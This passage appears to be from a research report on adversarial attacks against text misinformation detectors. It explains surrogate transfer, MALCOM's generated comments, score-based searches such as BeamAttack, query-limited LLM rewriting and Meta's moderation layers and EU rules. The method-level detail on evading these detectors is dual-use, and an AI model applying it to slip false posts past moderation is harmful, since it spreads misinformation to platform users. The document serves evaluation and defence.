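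That 75% is a robust accuracy in the strict sense because the evaluators tested every version in the allowed set, but that set contains only the original and three rewrites. Two annotators checked 60 rewritten texts and agreed that 58 kept the factual claims, so the labels were probably right in most cases.

Performance was worse on changes not included in the training. On four sets of PolitiFact articles that other researchers had rewritten in the styles of particular publishers, accuracy ranged from 82% to 89%, compared with 94% on the originals. AdSent did better on two sets and worse on the other two. When the detector trained on English entertainment news judged Chinese posts, it was right on only 61% of the originals, and the three rewrites flipped 18.80% of those correct verdicts.

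All of these tests used rewrites prepared without using the trained detector. An adaptive attack would use the detector's parameters to find the words in each article that the verdict now depends on, then request new rewrites until one got past it. An evaluator could run such a test, since Llama's parameters are public and the extra training takes little compute, and the 75% figure might fall a long way.

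## What attackers achieve without the model's weights

Attackers who lack a detector's weights can't push its accuracy below its robust accuracy with the same allowed changes. Only experiments can show how far above that level its accuracy stays under their attacks. These attackers can make adversarial examples on a surrogate model and hope that they transfer to the target detector. They can also submit variants to the target and learn from the scores it returns, or only its verdicts.

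### Transfer from a surrogate model

Transfer works when two models respond to the same features. The toy detector computes $z = 2x_1 - x_2$ from a post's loaded wording $x_1$ and its sourcing $x_2$, and flags the post when $z$ is above 0. Suppose an attacker who can't see this formula trains a surrogate on similar posts and gets $z' = 1.5x_1 - 1.5x_2$. Starting from the false post at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.6$, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to make the wording milder and the sourcing better in equal steps. The post reaches the surrogate's threshold at $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.8$. But the target detector still flags it, because $z$ is 0.8 there and the score has fallen only from 0.80 to 0.69.

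The direction was nearly right, but the attacker stopped too early. For two models of this simple kind, with weights $w$ for the target and $w'$ for the surrogate, a move of length $d$ against the surrogate's gradient changes the target's $z$ by

$$\Delta z = -d\,\|w\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w'$. In the example $\cos\theta$ is 0.95, so each step has 95% of the effect that a step along the target's own gradient would have. If the surrogate had learned to rely on something else entirely, such as exclamation marks, $\cos\theta$ would be near 0 and the attack would do almost nothing to the target.

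An attacker can compensate for a poor match between the surrogate and the target by changing the post more than is needed to fool the surrogate. At $x_1 = 0.45$ and $x_2 = 1$, the post gets past the target too. But the attacker can't tell from the surrogate how much change is enough, and in a real text a larger change means changing more words, which makes the correct label more likely to change as well. A poor match may also explain why few attacks transferred between CNN image detectors and CLIP-based ones.

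### Malicious comments and how well they transfer

*MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) provides the most direct test of transfer between text-based misinformation detectors. It trains a generator to write comments that change a detector's verdict on the article above them. A new comment doesn't change whether the article is true, so the correct label stays the same and no similarity check is needed.

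The generator minimises the sum of four losses with equal weight:

$$\min_G \; L_{\text{language}} + L_{\text{style}} + L_{\text{topic}} + L_{\text{attack}}.$$

$L_{\text{language}}$ falls as the generator gets better at predicting real comments word by word. $L_{\text{style}}$ comes from a second network that learns to tell real comments from generated ones while the generator learns to fool it. $L_{\text{topic}}$ measures the difference between the generated comments and the articles' titles. $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the detector's loss for the verdict the attacker wants. If the attacker wants "real", this loss is $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the detector gives that the article is fake after the comment is added. A comment that lowers $p$ from 0.8 to 0.3 reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.36.

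Le and colleagues pass the detector's gradient back to the generator with the Gumbel-softmax, the method that Guo and colleagues later used to attack BERT. The attacker therefore needs a detector's parameters during training, but that detector can be a surrogate for the target. After training, the generator writes comments for new articles without gradients.

The experiments used GossipCop, which has 4,792 celebrity news articles with 116,308 comments, and PHEME, which has about 5,500 rumours and non-rumours from Twitter with 52,612 comments. Le and colleagues kept a tenth of each for testing. The five detector designs were not very accurate, scoring from 65% to 76% on GossipCop and from 61% to 78% on PHEME. A detector that labelled everything "real" would be right on about 60% of GossipCop and 64% of PHEME, so the lowest accuracy was only slightly above that baseline on GossipCop and was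 below it on PHEME. Verdicts this uncertain are probably easier to flip than those of a stronger detector.

In the main test, the articles had no comments yet, so the detector received only the attacker's comments. The surrogate was a recurrent network, which processes comments in order. With MALCOM's comments, it classified GossipCop articles as "real" 98% of the time. The attack seemed to transfer almost perfectly, since five detectors whose parameters the attacker had not used gave the same verdict 88% to 96% of the time.

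But much of this success was possible without an attack. Le and colleagues also tried copying a real comment from a related article that had the label they wanted. For an article about the actress Renée Zellweger, the copied comment was "her dad gave her a great smile". Copied comments succeeded 50% of the time on the surrogate and 67% to 80% of the time on the other five. The definition of success also leaves it unclear whether the count includes real articles that the detector would have passed anyway. The table shows each attack's success rate on GossipCop minus the rate for copied comments, in percentage points.

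| Attack | Surrogate | Five other detectors | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal trigger | +43 | −3 to +13 | +5 |
| HotFlip | +31 | +6 to +15 | +10 |
| TextBugger | +25 | +1 to +7 | +4 |
| MALCOM | +48 | +10 to +27 | +20 |

The universal trigger lost about 90% of its gain when used against another detector, and MALCOM lost about 60%. The trigger easily beat HotFlip on the surrogate, but HotFlip's gain on the other detectors was twice the trigger's. An evaluator who knew only the white-box results would have wrongly judged the trigger to be the greater threat of the two to a detector with private weights.

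The subtraction slightly understates transfer, because the copied comments did so well on the other five detectors that they left only 20 to 33 points to gain. As a share of the possible gain, MALCOM achieved 96% on the surrogate and between 45% and 88% elsewhere. The trigger achieved 86% on the surrogate but at most 40% elsewhere, and on one detector it did worse than the copied comment. MALCOM's comments transfer fairly well by either measure, but the triggers don't.

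Realism does not seem to explain MALCOM's success, although comments that resemble real ones might exploit cues that every detector learns. When Le and colleagues trained a version without the style and topic losses, its average success rate on the five detectors was still 92%. A likelier reason is that MALCOM generates a whole comment, whereas the trigger attack in this test could only put a few words in front of a copied comment, and had to choose them from 30 words typical of the article's topic.

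Small differences in these figures mean little. One of the five detectors was a recurrent network of the same design as the surrogate, yet copied comments succeeded 69% of the time on it and 50% on the surrogate. That 19-point gap is larger than most of the gains from transfer. The results on PHEME are broadly similar. MALCOM gained 18 points on the surrogate and 7 to 17 on the other detectors, while the trigger gained 17 points on the surrogate and between −4 and +9 on the others.

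Le and colleagues trained all the detectors, including the surrogate, on the same articles. They argue that attackers and operators will tend to use much the same training data, because reliably labelled fake news is scarce and fact-checkers usually publish it. They also list this assumption as a limitation. If a platform trained its detector on posts it had labelled itself, the detector would behave differently from any surrogate an outsider could train, and the study does not show how well attacks would then transfer.

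Other people's comments also weaken the attack. On articles with up to 20 existing comments, MALCOM still succeeded against the surrogate at least 80% of the time if the attacker added at least four comments for every ten already there. The trigger needed one added comment for every existing one to match that rate. An attacker therefore needs only a handful of fake accounts for a new article but a large number for a popular one.

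### Searching with the detector's scores

An attacker who can query the target detector doesn't have to guess how closely a surrogate resembles it. BODEGA, a benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues, measures what such an attacker can do across four tasks (biased news, propaganda, fact checking and rumours) and four detectors, from a BiLSTM with a million parameters to a Gemma model with 7 billion. They ran eight published attacks on every combination, both targeted and untargeted, for a total of 256 experiments. Seven of the attacks use the detector's scores, and none computes a gradient. They counted queries but didn't limit them.

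The table gives the share of verdicts that three of the attacks flipped in the untargeted experiments, averaged over the four detectors, with the average number of queries per text in brackets. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most promising ones. DeepWordBug changes single letters.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | Genetic algorithm | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
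| Biased news | 90% (910) | 81% (1,741) | 33% (391) |
| Propaganda | 72% (76) | 84% (887) | 26% (27) |
| Fact checking | 83% (153) | 77% (846) | 31% (54) |
| Rumours | 62% (860) | 53% (2,605) | 19% (236) |

The number of queries varies mostly with the length of the text, because BERT-ATTACK masks every word once before it tries a replacement. An attacker with the weights could rank the words by gradient instead, which would save hundreds of queries per article. This saving is the clearest measure here of the advantage of white-box access, and it matters mainly when the operator limits queries.

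Rumours were the hardest target even with thousands of queries. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread carries its own hints about credibility, so the attacker has to change many of them. (They also warn that their similarity measure works badly on tweets.)

The abstract's most quoted result is that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. The figure compares BODEGA scores, not shares of flipped verdicts, and it comes from the targeted fact-checking test alone (0.52 for Gemma, 0.41 for BERT). On biased news, BERT was more vulnerable. The best attack scored 0.57 against it, after 754 queries per article, and only 0.31 against the larger Gemma, after 2,313. Averaged over the four tasks, the best targeted attacks scored 0.47 against BERT, 0.51 against the smaller Gemma and 0.45 against the larger one. Larger models were not consistently more or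 less robust than smaller ones.

### Nearly every verdict flipped, at a price

BODEGA took its attacks from a general toolkit. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest called InCrediblAE, in which six teams designed attacks specifically for misinformation detectors. The organisers added a fifth task, on tweets about COVID-19, and gave the teams the scores of three detectors: the BiLSTM and BERT from BODEGA, and a RoBERTa model that the teams first saw a week before the deadline. The organisers had fine-tuned the RoBERTa on adversarial examples from BERT-ATTACK to make it more robust.

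The hardening helped mainly against BERT-ATTACK itself, and not on every task. BERT-ATTACK flipped 70% of BERT's verdicts on propaganda but only 32% of the hardened RoBERTa's. The figures were 96% and 67% on biased news, and 77% and 79% on fact checking, where there was no benefit. Some of the difference may come from RoBERTa being a different model from BERT. The team TextTrojaners flipped 97% to 100% of the hardened detector's verdicts on four tasks and 87% on rumours.

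That team's attack was a version of BeamAttack, which *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. Like BERT-ATTACK, it ranks words by their effect on the detector's score and uses a language model to propose replacements, but it can also delete a word or leave it unchanged. It uses beam search, as HotFlip does. If the search keeps 60 partly changed versions of the text and tries 80 replacements for each, one step can take 4,800 queries to the detector. After finding several versions that flip the verdict, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original.

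Fazla and colleagues claim a success rate of over 99% in their abstract, but in their analysis they give 97.16%, which matches the figures in their table. The lowest rate was 80%, for BERT on rumours. The contest included no gradient attack for comparison, but one could have done little better than either overall rate. An attacker with unlimited access to these detectors' scores doesn't need gradients to flip most of their verdicts. White-box access could only have made the search more efficient or the changes less harmful to the meaning.

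The number of queries is a serious obstacle, however. BeamAttack needed 15,458 queries per thread for the hardened detector on rumours. At a hundred submissions a day, that would take five months, and few people would still care about the rumour by then. Most of the queries aren't necessary for success, though. In a small test on 30 propaganda sentences, Fazla and colleagues varied the number of versions that the search keeps. With 10 versions, it used 531 queries and flipped 93% of the hardened detector's verdicts. With 20, it used 1,334 and flipped all of them. Keeping 100 versions took 16,500 queries and only raised the BODEGA score from 0.47 to 0.55. The score rose because the altered sentences were closer to the originals.

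The contest also shows that an attack's success rate means little without a check on whether the altered texts keep their original meaning. For each team, two people took 100 altered fact-checking texts that had flipped the hardened detector's verdict and compared them with the originals. A third person settled disagreements. The table combines their judgements with the share of verdicts flipped. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how often each attack flipped the verdict and kept the meaning.

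| Team | BODEGA score | Verdicts flipped | Kept the meaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest automatic scores did worst when people judged whether the attacks preserved meaning. TextTrojaners' method, BeamAttack, changed the claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" to say that it "stopped being pants". Its replacements have to fit the sentence grammatically, but they don't have to be related to the original word. BLEURT, the model that grades semantic similarity in BODEGA, barely penalized such changes. TextTrojaners' successful attacks on this task averaged 0.84 and SINAI's averaged 0.89, although people judged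 that 7% of TextTrojaners' texts and 99% of SINAI's preserved the meaning.

The estimates in the last column probably understate what an attacker could achieve, because the judges would have rejected a false claim that swapped one wrong year for another, even though it was still false. The judges also disagreed fairly often, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52. Even with these limitations, MMU_NLP flipped an estimated 65% of the hardened detector's verdicts with the meaning intact, using about 200 queries per text. This is better evidence than the 97% figure that attackers don't need gradients.

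SINAI and MMU_NLP relied largely on replacing letters with look-alikes, which people hardly notice. Przybyła and colleagues caution in their overview that readers may distrust a post with odd letters, an effect the evaluation didn't measure. A program can convert many look-alike letters back before the detector processes the text, so part of this weakness may be easy to fix. That wouldn't stop word-level attacks, but on fact checking most of those failed to preserve the claim.

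### When the attacker gets few queries

A success rate depends on the query budget, and a single number conceals this. If $Q_i$ is the number of queries an attack needs for item $i$ (infinite if it never succeeds), its success rate within a budget of $q$ queries is

$$S(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[Q_i \le q].$$

Which attack is stronger depends on how many queries the attacker can make per item. Suppose one attack flips 30% of verdicts within 10 queries and fails on the rest, while another flips 95% but needs 400 queries each time. With a limit of 50 queries, the first succeeds on 30% of items and the second on none. With a limit of 1,000, the first still succeeds on 30% and the second on 95%.

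*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* tests BODEGA's detectors with a limit of 50 queries per text. Its method, TREPAT, uses an LLM to suggest rewordings. In the task with the shortest texts, which average 24.4 words, 50 queries were enough to flip more than 30% of BERT's verdicts. BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack both used nearly all their queries or ran out. Without a limit, BeamAttack had flipped 98% of BERT's verdicts on propaganda sentences of about that length, but needed 1,373 queries on average. A realistic query limit therefore greatly reduces the attacker's success rate, but on short texts the rate is still high enough to be useful.

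TREPAT's advantage over BERT-ATTACK was clearest on longer texts, probably because a rewording can change a whole phrase at once. An attack that masks one word at a time would use up 50 queries before it had tested a sixth of a typical news article. A search that kept several versions, as BeamAttack does, preserved the meaning better but succeeded less often. The choice of LLM made little difference, and a different one did best in each task.

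An attacker can also spread the queries needed for learning over many texts. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) describes XARELLO, an attack that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to learn from its earlier successes and failures against the same detector. Someone who posts misinformation every day could do this. Suppose such an attacker uses 50,000 queries for practice and then 20 for each new text. The average is 520 queries per text after 100 texts and 25 after 10,000. An evaluator should report the practice queries separately, because a count for the attacked texts alone would suggest that the attack needs few queries even for the first post.

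### When the attacker sees only verdicts

Without scores, the attacker can't tell a change that nearly worked from one that did nothing. This is only a small handicap in the toy detector, where someone who knows that loaded wording is the problem can repeatedly test the midpoint between a version that passes and one that doesn't. Each query halves the range, so seven queries locate the threshold at $x_1 = 0.3$ to within 0.01. But there is no midpoint between two phrasings of a claim in real text, and a verdict of "non-credible" doesn't show which word to change next.

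Attacks of this kind therefore tend to rewrite the whole text and try again. If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of getting past the detector, the chance of at least one success in $q$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^q.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.06$, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - (1 - p)^{10}$, or 46%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from failures and some claims resist every rewriting, but the formula shows how a method that usually fails on a single attempt can still succeed on many claims.

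CAMOUFLAGE uses language models to rewrite a claim after each failed attempt, with about ten queries per claim. Bethany and colleagues tested it on four complete fact-checking systems, two from academic research and two in real use, which look up evidence before reaching a verdict. On average, about 47% of the attacks succeeded. That is half of BeamAttack's success rate, but BeamAttack used the classifier's scores, made thousands of queries and had an easier target, a single classifier that received its evidence along with the claim. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* extends the approach to LLM agents.

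*EvoHarmBench* (August 2026) reports the nearest figure for current models, an average success rate of 80.3% against seven leading language models after twelve rounds. Its categories don't include misinformation, so it is only indirect evidence about the detectors discussed here. It does suggest that greater capability hasn't made such models immune to repeated attempts. By the formula above, a 12.5% chance of success per round would give 80% after twelve rounds, so the models may resist most individual attempts. A round may also involve more than one query, and the benchmark defines success differently from BODEGA. To rank *EvoHarmBench* against CAMOUFLAGE or BeamAttack, an evaluator would have to run all three on the same false claims, with the same number of queries and the same people judging whether each claim was still false.

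## What the results mean for a deployed moderation system

In a test, an attack succeeds when it changes the detector's verdict. On a platform, the verdict is only one of several things that determine how many people see a false post. To estimate the damage, an operator also needs to know what the platform does in response to the verdict, what else might stop the post and how many people use the attack.

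### Where the detector sits

Most of the attacks on text change a post's wording. The table shows how this affects each part of a typical moderation system.

| Part of the system | What it uses | Effect of changing the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Sign-up data, behaviour, past violations | None |
| Detector | The text, pictures and sometimes replies | Lowers the score if the attack works |
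| Matching | Similarity to posts that fact-checkers have rated | May break the match |
| Human review | A person's reading of the post | Usually small, if the post reaches a reviewer |
| Ranking, labels and removal | Scores, matches and human ratings | Depends on which of these the attack has changed |
| Rate limits and penalties | Number of posts, past violations | None, but failed attempts count against the account |
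| Retraining | Recently labelled posts | May remove the weakness later |

An operator can attach different actions to different scores. Suppose a platform sends posts that score above 0.5 to human reviewers, also ranks those above 0.8 lower in people's feeds, and removes those above 0.98. An attack that lowers a post's score from 0.99 to 0.70 prevents the removal and the demotion, but a reviewer may still see the post. An evaluator would count this attack as a success when testing at a threshold of 0.8 but as a failure at 0.5.

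If the detector's score determines which posts reviewers see, a post with a low score does not reach them. The reviewers therefore add no protection against an attack that lowers a post's score.

### What Meta still automates

Documents from 2025 and 2026 by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show how one large company combines these parts. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, in a version from January 2025, describes the process outside the United States. Software predicts which posts are likely to be misinformation from signals such as user reports and comments that express disbelief. Meta may show these posts lower in the feed until a fact-checker has reviewed them. Independent fact-checkers then rate posts, including some that they find themselves. Meta adds notices to posts rated false and greatly reduces their distribution, and it does the same for nearly identical posts. The prediction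 alone can therefore demote a post temporarily, but lasting measures require a fact-checker to have rated that post or a nearly identical one.

Meta no longer works with fact-checkers or shows their labels in the United States, according to its *Our approach to misinformation* (2025). Users write Community Notes instead, and a note appears only if contributors who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or could interfere with voting, and the policy doesn't limit these removals to particular countries.

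In its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, Meta says it demoted over 7.2 million pieces of content on Facebook and over 38,000 on Instagram as "likely misinformation" in the European Economic Area. These counts don't separate software predictions from fact-checkers' ratings and matches, so they don't show how much a detector did on its own. Meta also reports removing over 3.4 million pieces from Facebook there in the same period, in a category that combines harmful health misinformation, interference with voting or censuses, and inauthentic behaviour.

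Advertisements go through a stricter process. Meta holds each one for 24 hours while software and human reviewers check its text, pictures and the page it links to. According to the report's summary, Meta removed over 6 million ads for violating its misinformation policy, but the detailed table lists over 250,000 for health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and interference with voting or censuses. The two figures may cover different categories, but the gap makes it hard to use either one.

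Account checks don't depend on the content of posts. Meta blocks some fake accounts as people try to create them, removes others at sign-up and looks for the rest by how they behave later. It acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025. When it takes down a coordinated network, the posts disappear with the accounts, even if their wording would have fooled a detector. Meta acknowledges that no such system can catch everything.

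Automated moderation is expanding in at least some areas. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces the deployment of more advanced AI systems to enforce the company's rules, though the announcement covers all kinds of violating content, not just misinformation.

### From attack success to missed posts

Attack success rates usually count only items that the detector would otherwise have classified correctly. Let $m$ be the share of false posts that the detector misses without an attack, $u$ the share whose authors use the attack, and $a$ the attack's success rate. The miss rate becomes

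$$M = m + (1-m)\,u\,a.$$

Suppose the detector catches 9,000 of 10,000 false posts and the attack works 95% of the time. If 2% of the people posting them use the attack and everyone posts equally often, they write 200 of the false posts. The detector would have caught 180 of these, and the attack gets 171 of them through. Misses rise from 1,000 to 1,171, or 11.7% of false posts. If half use the attack, misses rise to 5,275, or 52.8%.

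The number of posts can be a poor guide to harm. Suppose the 2% who use the attack are professionals whose posts would attract 40% of all views of false content. Weighting posts by views replaces the 2% in the formula with 40%, which raises the miss rate to 44.2%. If their posts would attract only 0.2% of the views, the miss rate is 10.2%.

Science Feedback (2026), a fact-checking organisation, uses a method that could supply part of the missing data. It collected about 3.3 million posts on five topics from six platforms, then drew random samples of 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views. Professional fact-checkers annotated the samples. A sample like this shows what people see, but it is small for detecting a rare attack. If 10% of the 500 posts were false, an attack behind 2% of the views of false posts would account for about one of those 50 posts.

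Demotion also changes the calculation, because people still see some of the posts that the detector catches. If demotion cuts those posts' views by 80% and all posts have the same potential reach, false posts keep 28% of their potential views without an attack, 29.4% if 2% of posters use the attack, and 62.2% if half do.

A second check may catch some false posts that the detector misses. Suppose it examines every post that the detector passes and catches 60% of the ordinary false ones. The table shows how many false posts get past both checks. The last column assumes that the second check misses every post that the attack got past the detector.

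| Posters using the attack | Detector alone | Second check unaffected by the attack | Second check fails on the same posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 11.7% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Half | 52.8% | 21.1% | 46.8% |

Adding a second check does little against a widespread attack if the same changes fool it too. Matching posts to claims that have already been rated likely has this weakness. Meta generally doesn't add a notice to a post that makes a similar claim in different words, because a small difference in phrasing can change whether the claim is true. Someone who rewords a known falsehood to fool the detector may therefore also stop it from matching the rated version.

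The second check may also catch very little. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* found corrective notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X. The posts AFP checked aren't a random sample of false posts, but if notes reached 3% of the posts that a detector missed, a miss rate of 11.7% would fall only to 11.4%. Notes also add context without removing the post.

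### Reading too much into a successful attack

When an attack flips a detector's decision in the laboratory, it shows that one model, at one threshold, misclassified one item. A platform may use a different model or process the item before scoring it, for example by compressing an uploaded picture. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that platforms also don't offer the unlimited queries and scores that attackers had in BODEGA. The best evidence that an attack can evade a deployed system comes from a permitted test on that system, like the one that Nasr and colleagues ran on Gmail with the exact parameters of one component.

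Ignoring the other layers is also a mistake, although the size of their effect on attacked posts has been argued, not measured. Meta's figures show how many accounts it removed, but not how many adversarial examples those accounts would have posted. Przybyła and colleagues point out that people can easily notice many of the manipulations, and recommend using models to prioritise human moderators' work instead of making final decisions. This helps only if some posts reach reviewers without a high score from the model. Meta's fact-checkers can choose posts themselves, and Meta prioritises cases for its moderators by severity and virality. An attacked post that spreads widely may therefore reach a reviewer, but by then many people will have seen it.

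Model updates can also undo an attack. Many attacks stop as soon as the score falls below the threshold, so a small change in the parameters could push the score back above it. In the *MALCOM* experiments, universal triggers lost most of their effect on other detectors, which is indirect evidence for this. But an updated detector is probably more similar to its predecessor than those detectors were to one another, so an update could have a smaller effect.

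### Reading too little into it

White-box results matter even to an operator that keeps its model's parameters secret. Secrecy hides the exact gradient, but BeamAttack needed only the model's scores, and CAMOUFLAGE needed only its decisions. Platforms also reveal some decisions to users. Meta tells people when it removes their posts and when fact-checkers rate them, and an attacker can use each notice as the answer to a query.

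An attacker risks account penalties to get these answers. Meta reduces the distribution of accounts that repeatedly share content rated false, and it adds a strike to an account for most violations that lead to removal. Such penalties can limit an attacker more than a cap on the number of posts. They are less effective against someone with many fake accounts, so their effect depends on how well the account checks work.

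Operators can also overestimate their protection by treating similar detectors as independent. Przybyła and colleagues expect attacks on a fine-tuned BERT to work on other BERT-based detectors, because models with the same base share its weaknesses, but they didn't test this. Attacks transfer poorly between CNN and CLIP image detectors, which suggests that detectors from different families protect against more attacks than two versions of the same model. This result doesn't show how much a shared text encoder matters.

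The same problem can affect an operator's own statistics. Meta is starting to use AI to help measure how common violating content is. If a platform's measuring model shared weaknesses with its enforcement model, an attack could get posts past moderation and also keep them out of the count, so the measured prevalence would stay low however widely the attack spread. This failure is hypothetical, and there is no evidence here that it happens in Meta's system.

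There is better evidence that retraining does not always remove old weaknesses. In the InCrediblAE contest, BERT-ATTACK fooled the hardened RoBERTa on fact checking at least as easily as it fooled the ordinary BERT. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small LLMs on platform moderation data, and attack success fell by 3 points for one and rose slightly for the other two. An operator should therefore rerun old attacks on every new version, as well as search for new attacks.

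Training a detector against one kind of change may also leave it vulnerable to another. SheepDog is a detector trained on articles rewritten in the styles of different publishers. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* tested it on entertainment articles that an LLM had rewritten in a neutral tone. SheepDog caught 96.46% of the fake articles but recognised only 7.26% of the real ones as real. An operator who looked only at missed falsehoods would not have noticed that it was labelling most real articles fake.

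### When true posts look false

SheepDog's errors show how a detector can harm people who post accurate news. An attacker might cause such errors deliberately to suppress a report. In another experiment from the same study, a prompted Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 633 of 792 real entertainment articles. When an LLM rewrote those 633 articles, Llama labeled 299 of them fake after a rewrite in a negative tone, 260 after a positive one, and 81 after a neutral one.

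The figure for negative rewrites probably includes some articles that were no longer true. An expert compared ten negative rewrites from a different collection with their originals and found that seven kept the facts. If the same proportion held among the flipped entertainment articles, about 209 of the 633, or 33%, would be valid attacks. This estimate is very rough because the expert checked only ten rewrites.

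Someone who wants to suppress a rival's article usually can't rewrite it. They can publish a slanted copy, but this harms the original only if the platform treats the two as the same. If the detector takes comments as input, they can also comment on the original. Meta uses comments that express disbelief as one signal for predicting misinformation, and it may demote a post based on a prediction before anyone has reviewed it. A coordinated group could in principle exploit this by posting such comments on a rival's article. Meta's rule that the number of reports affects neither enforcement decisions nor response times offers some protection, but it doesn't cover comments. It is unknown how well such an attack would work.

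A detector can label true posts as false even without an attack. In the tone experiment, Llama was more likely to label real articles as fake when their tone was positive or negative than when it was neutral. The same bias might affect a distressed witness's post about a real disaster, although the experiment tested news articles, not eyewitness posts.

Adjusting a detector to miss fewer false posts can make it flag more true ones. Suppose a platform has a million true posts alongside the 10,000 false ones, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the true posts. It then flags 10,000 true posts, more than the 9,000 false ones it catches. If the operator lowers the threshold to recover the 171 posts lost to the attack, and the false positive rate rises to 1.5%, the detector flags another 5,000 true posts. The lower threshold may also catch other false posts, so the operator should weigh all the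 additional false posts caught against the additional true posts flagged.

Appeals correct some mistakes, though often slowly. People appealed over 120,000 of the 7.2 million Facebook demotions in Meta's report, and Meta restored 11,823 posts, roughly one in ten of the appealed cases but only 0.16% of all demotions. The true error rate could be much higher, because fewer than 2% of demotions led to an appeal. The median time to deal with an appeal was about five and a half days in most countries and almost 65 days in Italy. A true report about a breaking event may have lost most of its value by then.

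The reversal rate can vary widely. On Instagram, Meta restored 8,744 of just over 9,300 appealed items, or about 94%, in a category that combines health misinformation, interference with voting or censuses, and inauthentic behaviour. Some of these removals may have concerned the accounts' behaviour, so the restored items weren't necessarily true posts that a detector had judged false. But the figure is a good reason to publish errors separately for each policy and each kind of decision.

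### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report on automated moderation but sets no maximum error rate. Under Article 15, their transparency reports must describe the automated tools they use and any safeguards, and give indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Under Article 42, very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must report every six months and break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) is one such report.

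A platform could meet the duty to report an error rate without testing any adversarial examples. If it calculated the rate from successful appeals, the figure would also exclude false posts the system missed, because users don't appeal when their posts stay up.

The DSA also protects people whose posts a platform restricts. The platform must explain its decision, including whether it used automated means, and offer a way to complain. It may not decide complaints by automated means alone. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2025) points out that these transparency and appeal requirements apply equally to demotions and removals. An honest poster can base an appeal on the required explanation, but an attacker can also use it as feedback.

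The DSA comes closest to requiring robustness in its rules on systemic risk. Very large platforms must assess how content moderation and intentional manipulation of the service affect systemic risks, such as those to elections and public health. They must then take reasonable measures against those risks, and these measures can include testing and adapting their algorithms. An adversarial test of a misinformation detector would fit these requirements well, but the law doesn't mention such a test or set a pass mark.

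Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Like the DSA, the Act sets no general minimum for robust accuracy.

Article 15 of the AI Act probably doesn't apply to ordinary misinformation detectors, because it covers only high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, but not content moderation. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. A detector that demotes election falsehoods affects what voters read, but its purpose is to limit misinformation, so it most likely falls outside that entry. A system built to favour one side's posts would be more likely to fall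 within it.

If a detector is built on a large general-purpose model, the model's provider may also have to carry out adversarial testing, which the Act requires for such models with systemic risk. This testing concerns the risks of the model as a whole and doesn't measure how well a platform's detector resists a reworded rumour.

### What a usable test report contains

An evaluator's report should include enough detail for an operator to put the results into the miss-rate formula. Przybyła and colleagues recommend testing every content filter on real-world data with state-of-the-art attacks before deployment. Wei and colleagues call for evaluations to shift from measuring static detection accuracy to measuring risk across the whole system, taking the attacker's budget into account. The table lists what a report would need to include, with figures from an imaginary test on 1,000 false posts.

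| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | Full parameters of the text classifier, version and date given |
| Threshold | 0.8, where it flags 900 of the 1,000 false posts and 1% of true ones |
| Allowed changes | Up to three replaced words per post, with names and numbers fixed |
| Query budget | Unlimited on a private copy, with separate results for 10, 50 and 1,000 queries |
| Attacks pooled | One with gradients and one without, which together flip 560 of the 900 |
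| Validity checks | Two annotators per text, who judge that 450 of the 560 are still false |
| Part of the pipeline tested | Text classifier only, without matching, account checks or human review |

The raw success rate in this test is 62% (560 out of 900), and the confirmed rate is 50% (450 out of 900). With the confirmed rate, the formula gives a miss rate of 10.9% if 2% of posters use the attack and 32.5% if half do.

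An attack success rate measured at a threshold of 0.5 is of little use to an operator whose system acts at 0.8. Researchers should also report whether the attack made the detector miss misinformation or flag true posts. A separate test could measure how many true posts an attacker can get flagged using only changes available to an outsider, such as adding comments.

The result for unlimited queries applies to an attacker who has a leaked copy of the detector. On a live service, where each failed attempt may bring a penalty, the 10-query result may be closer to what most attackers could achieve.

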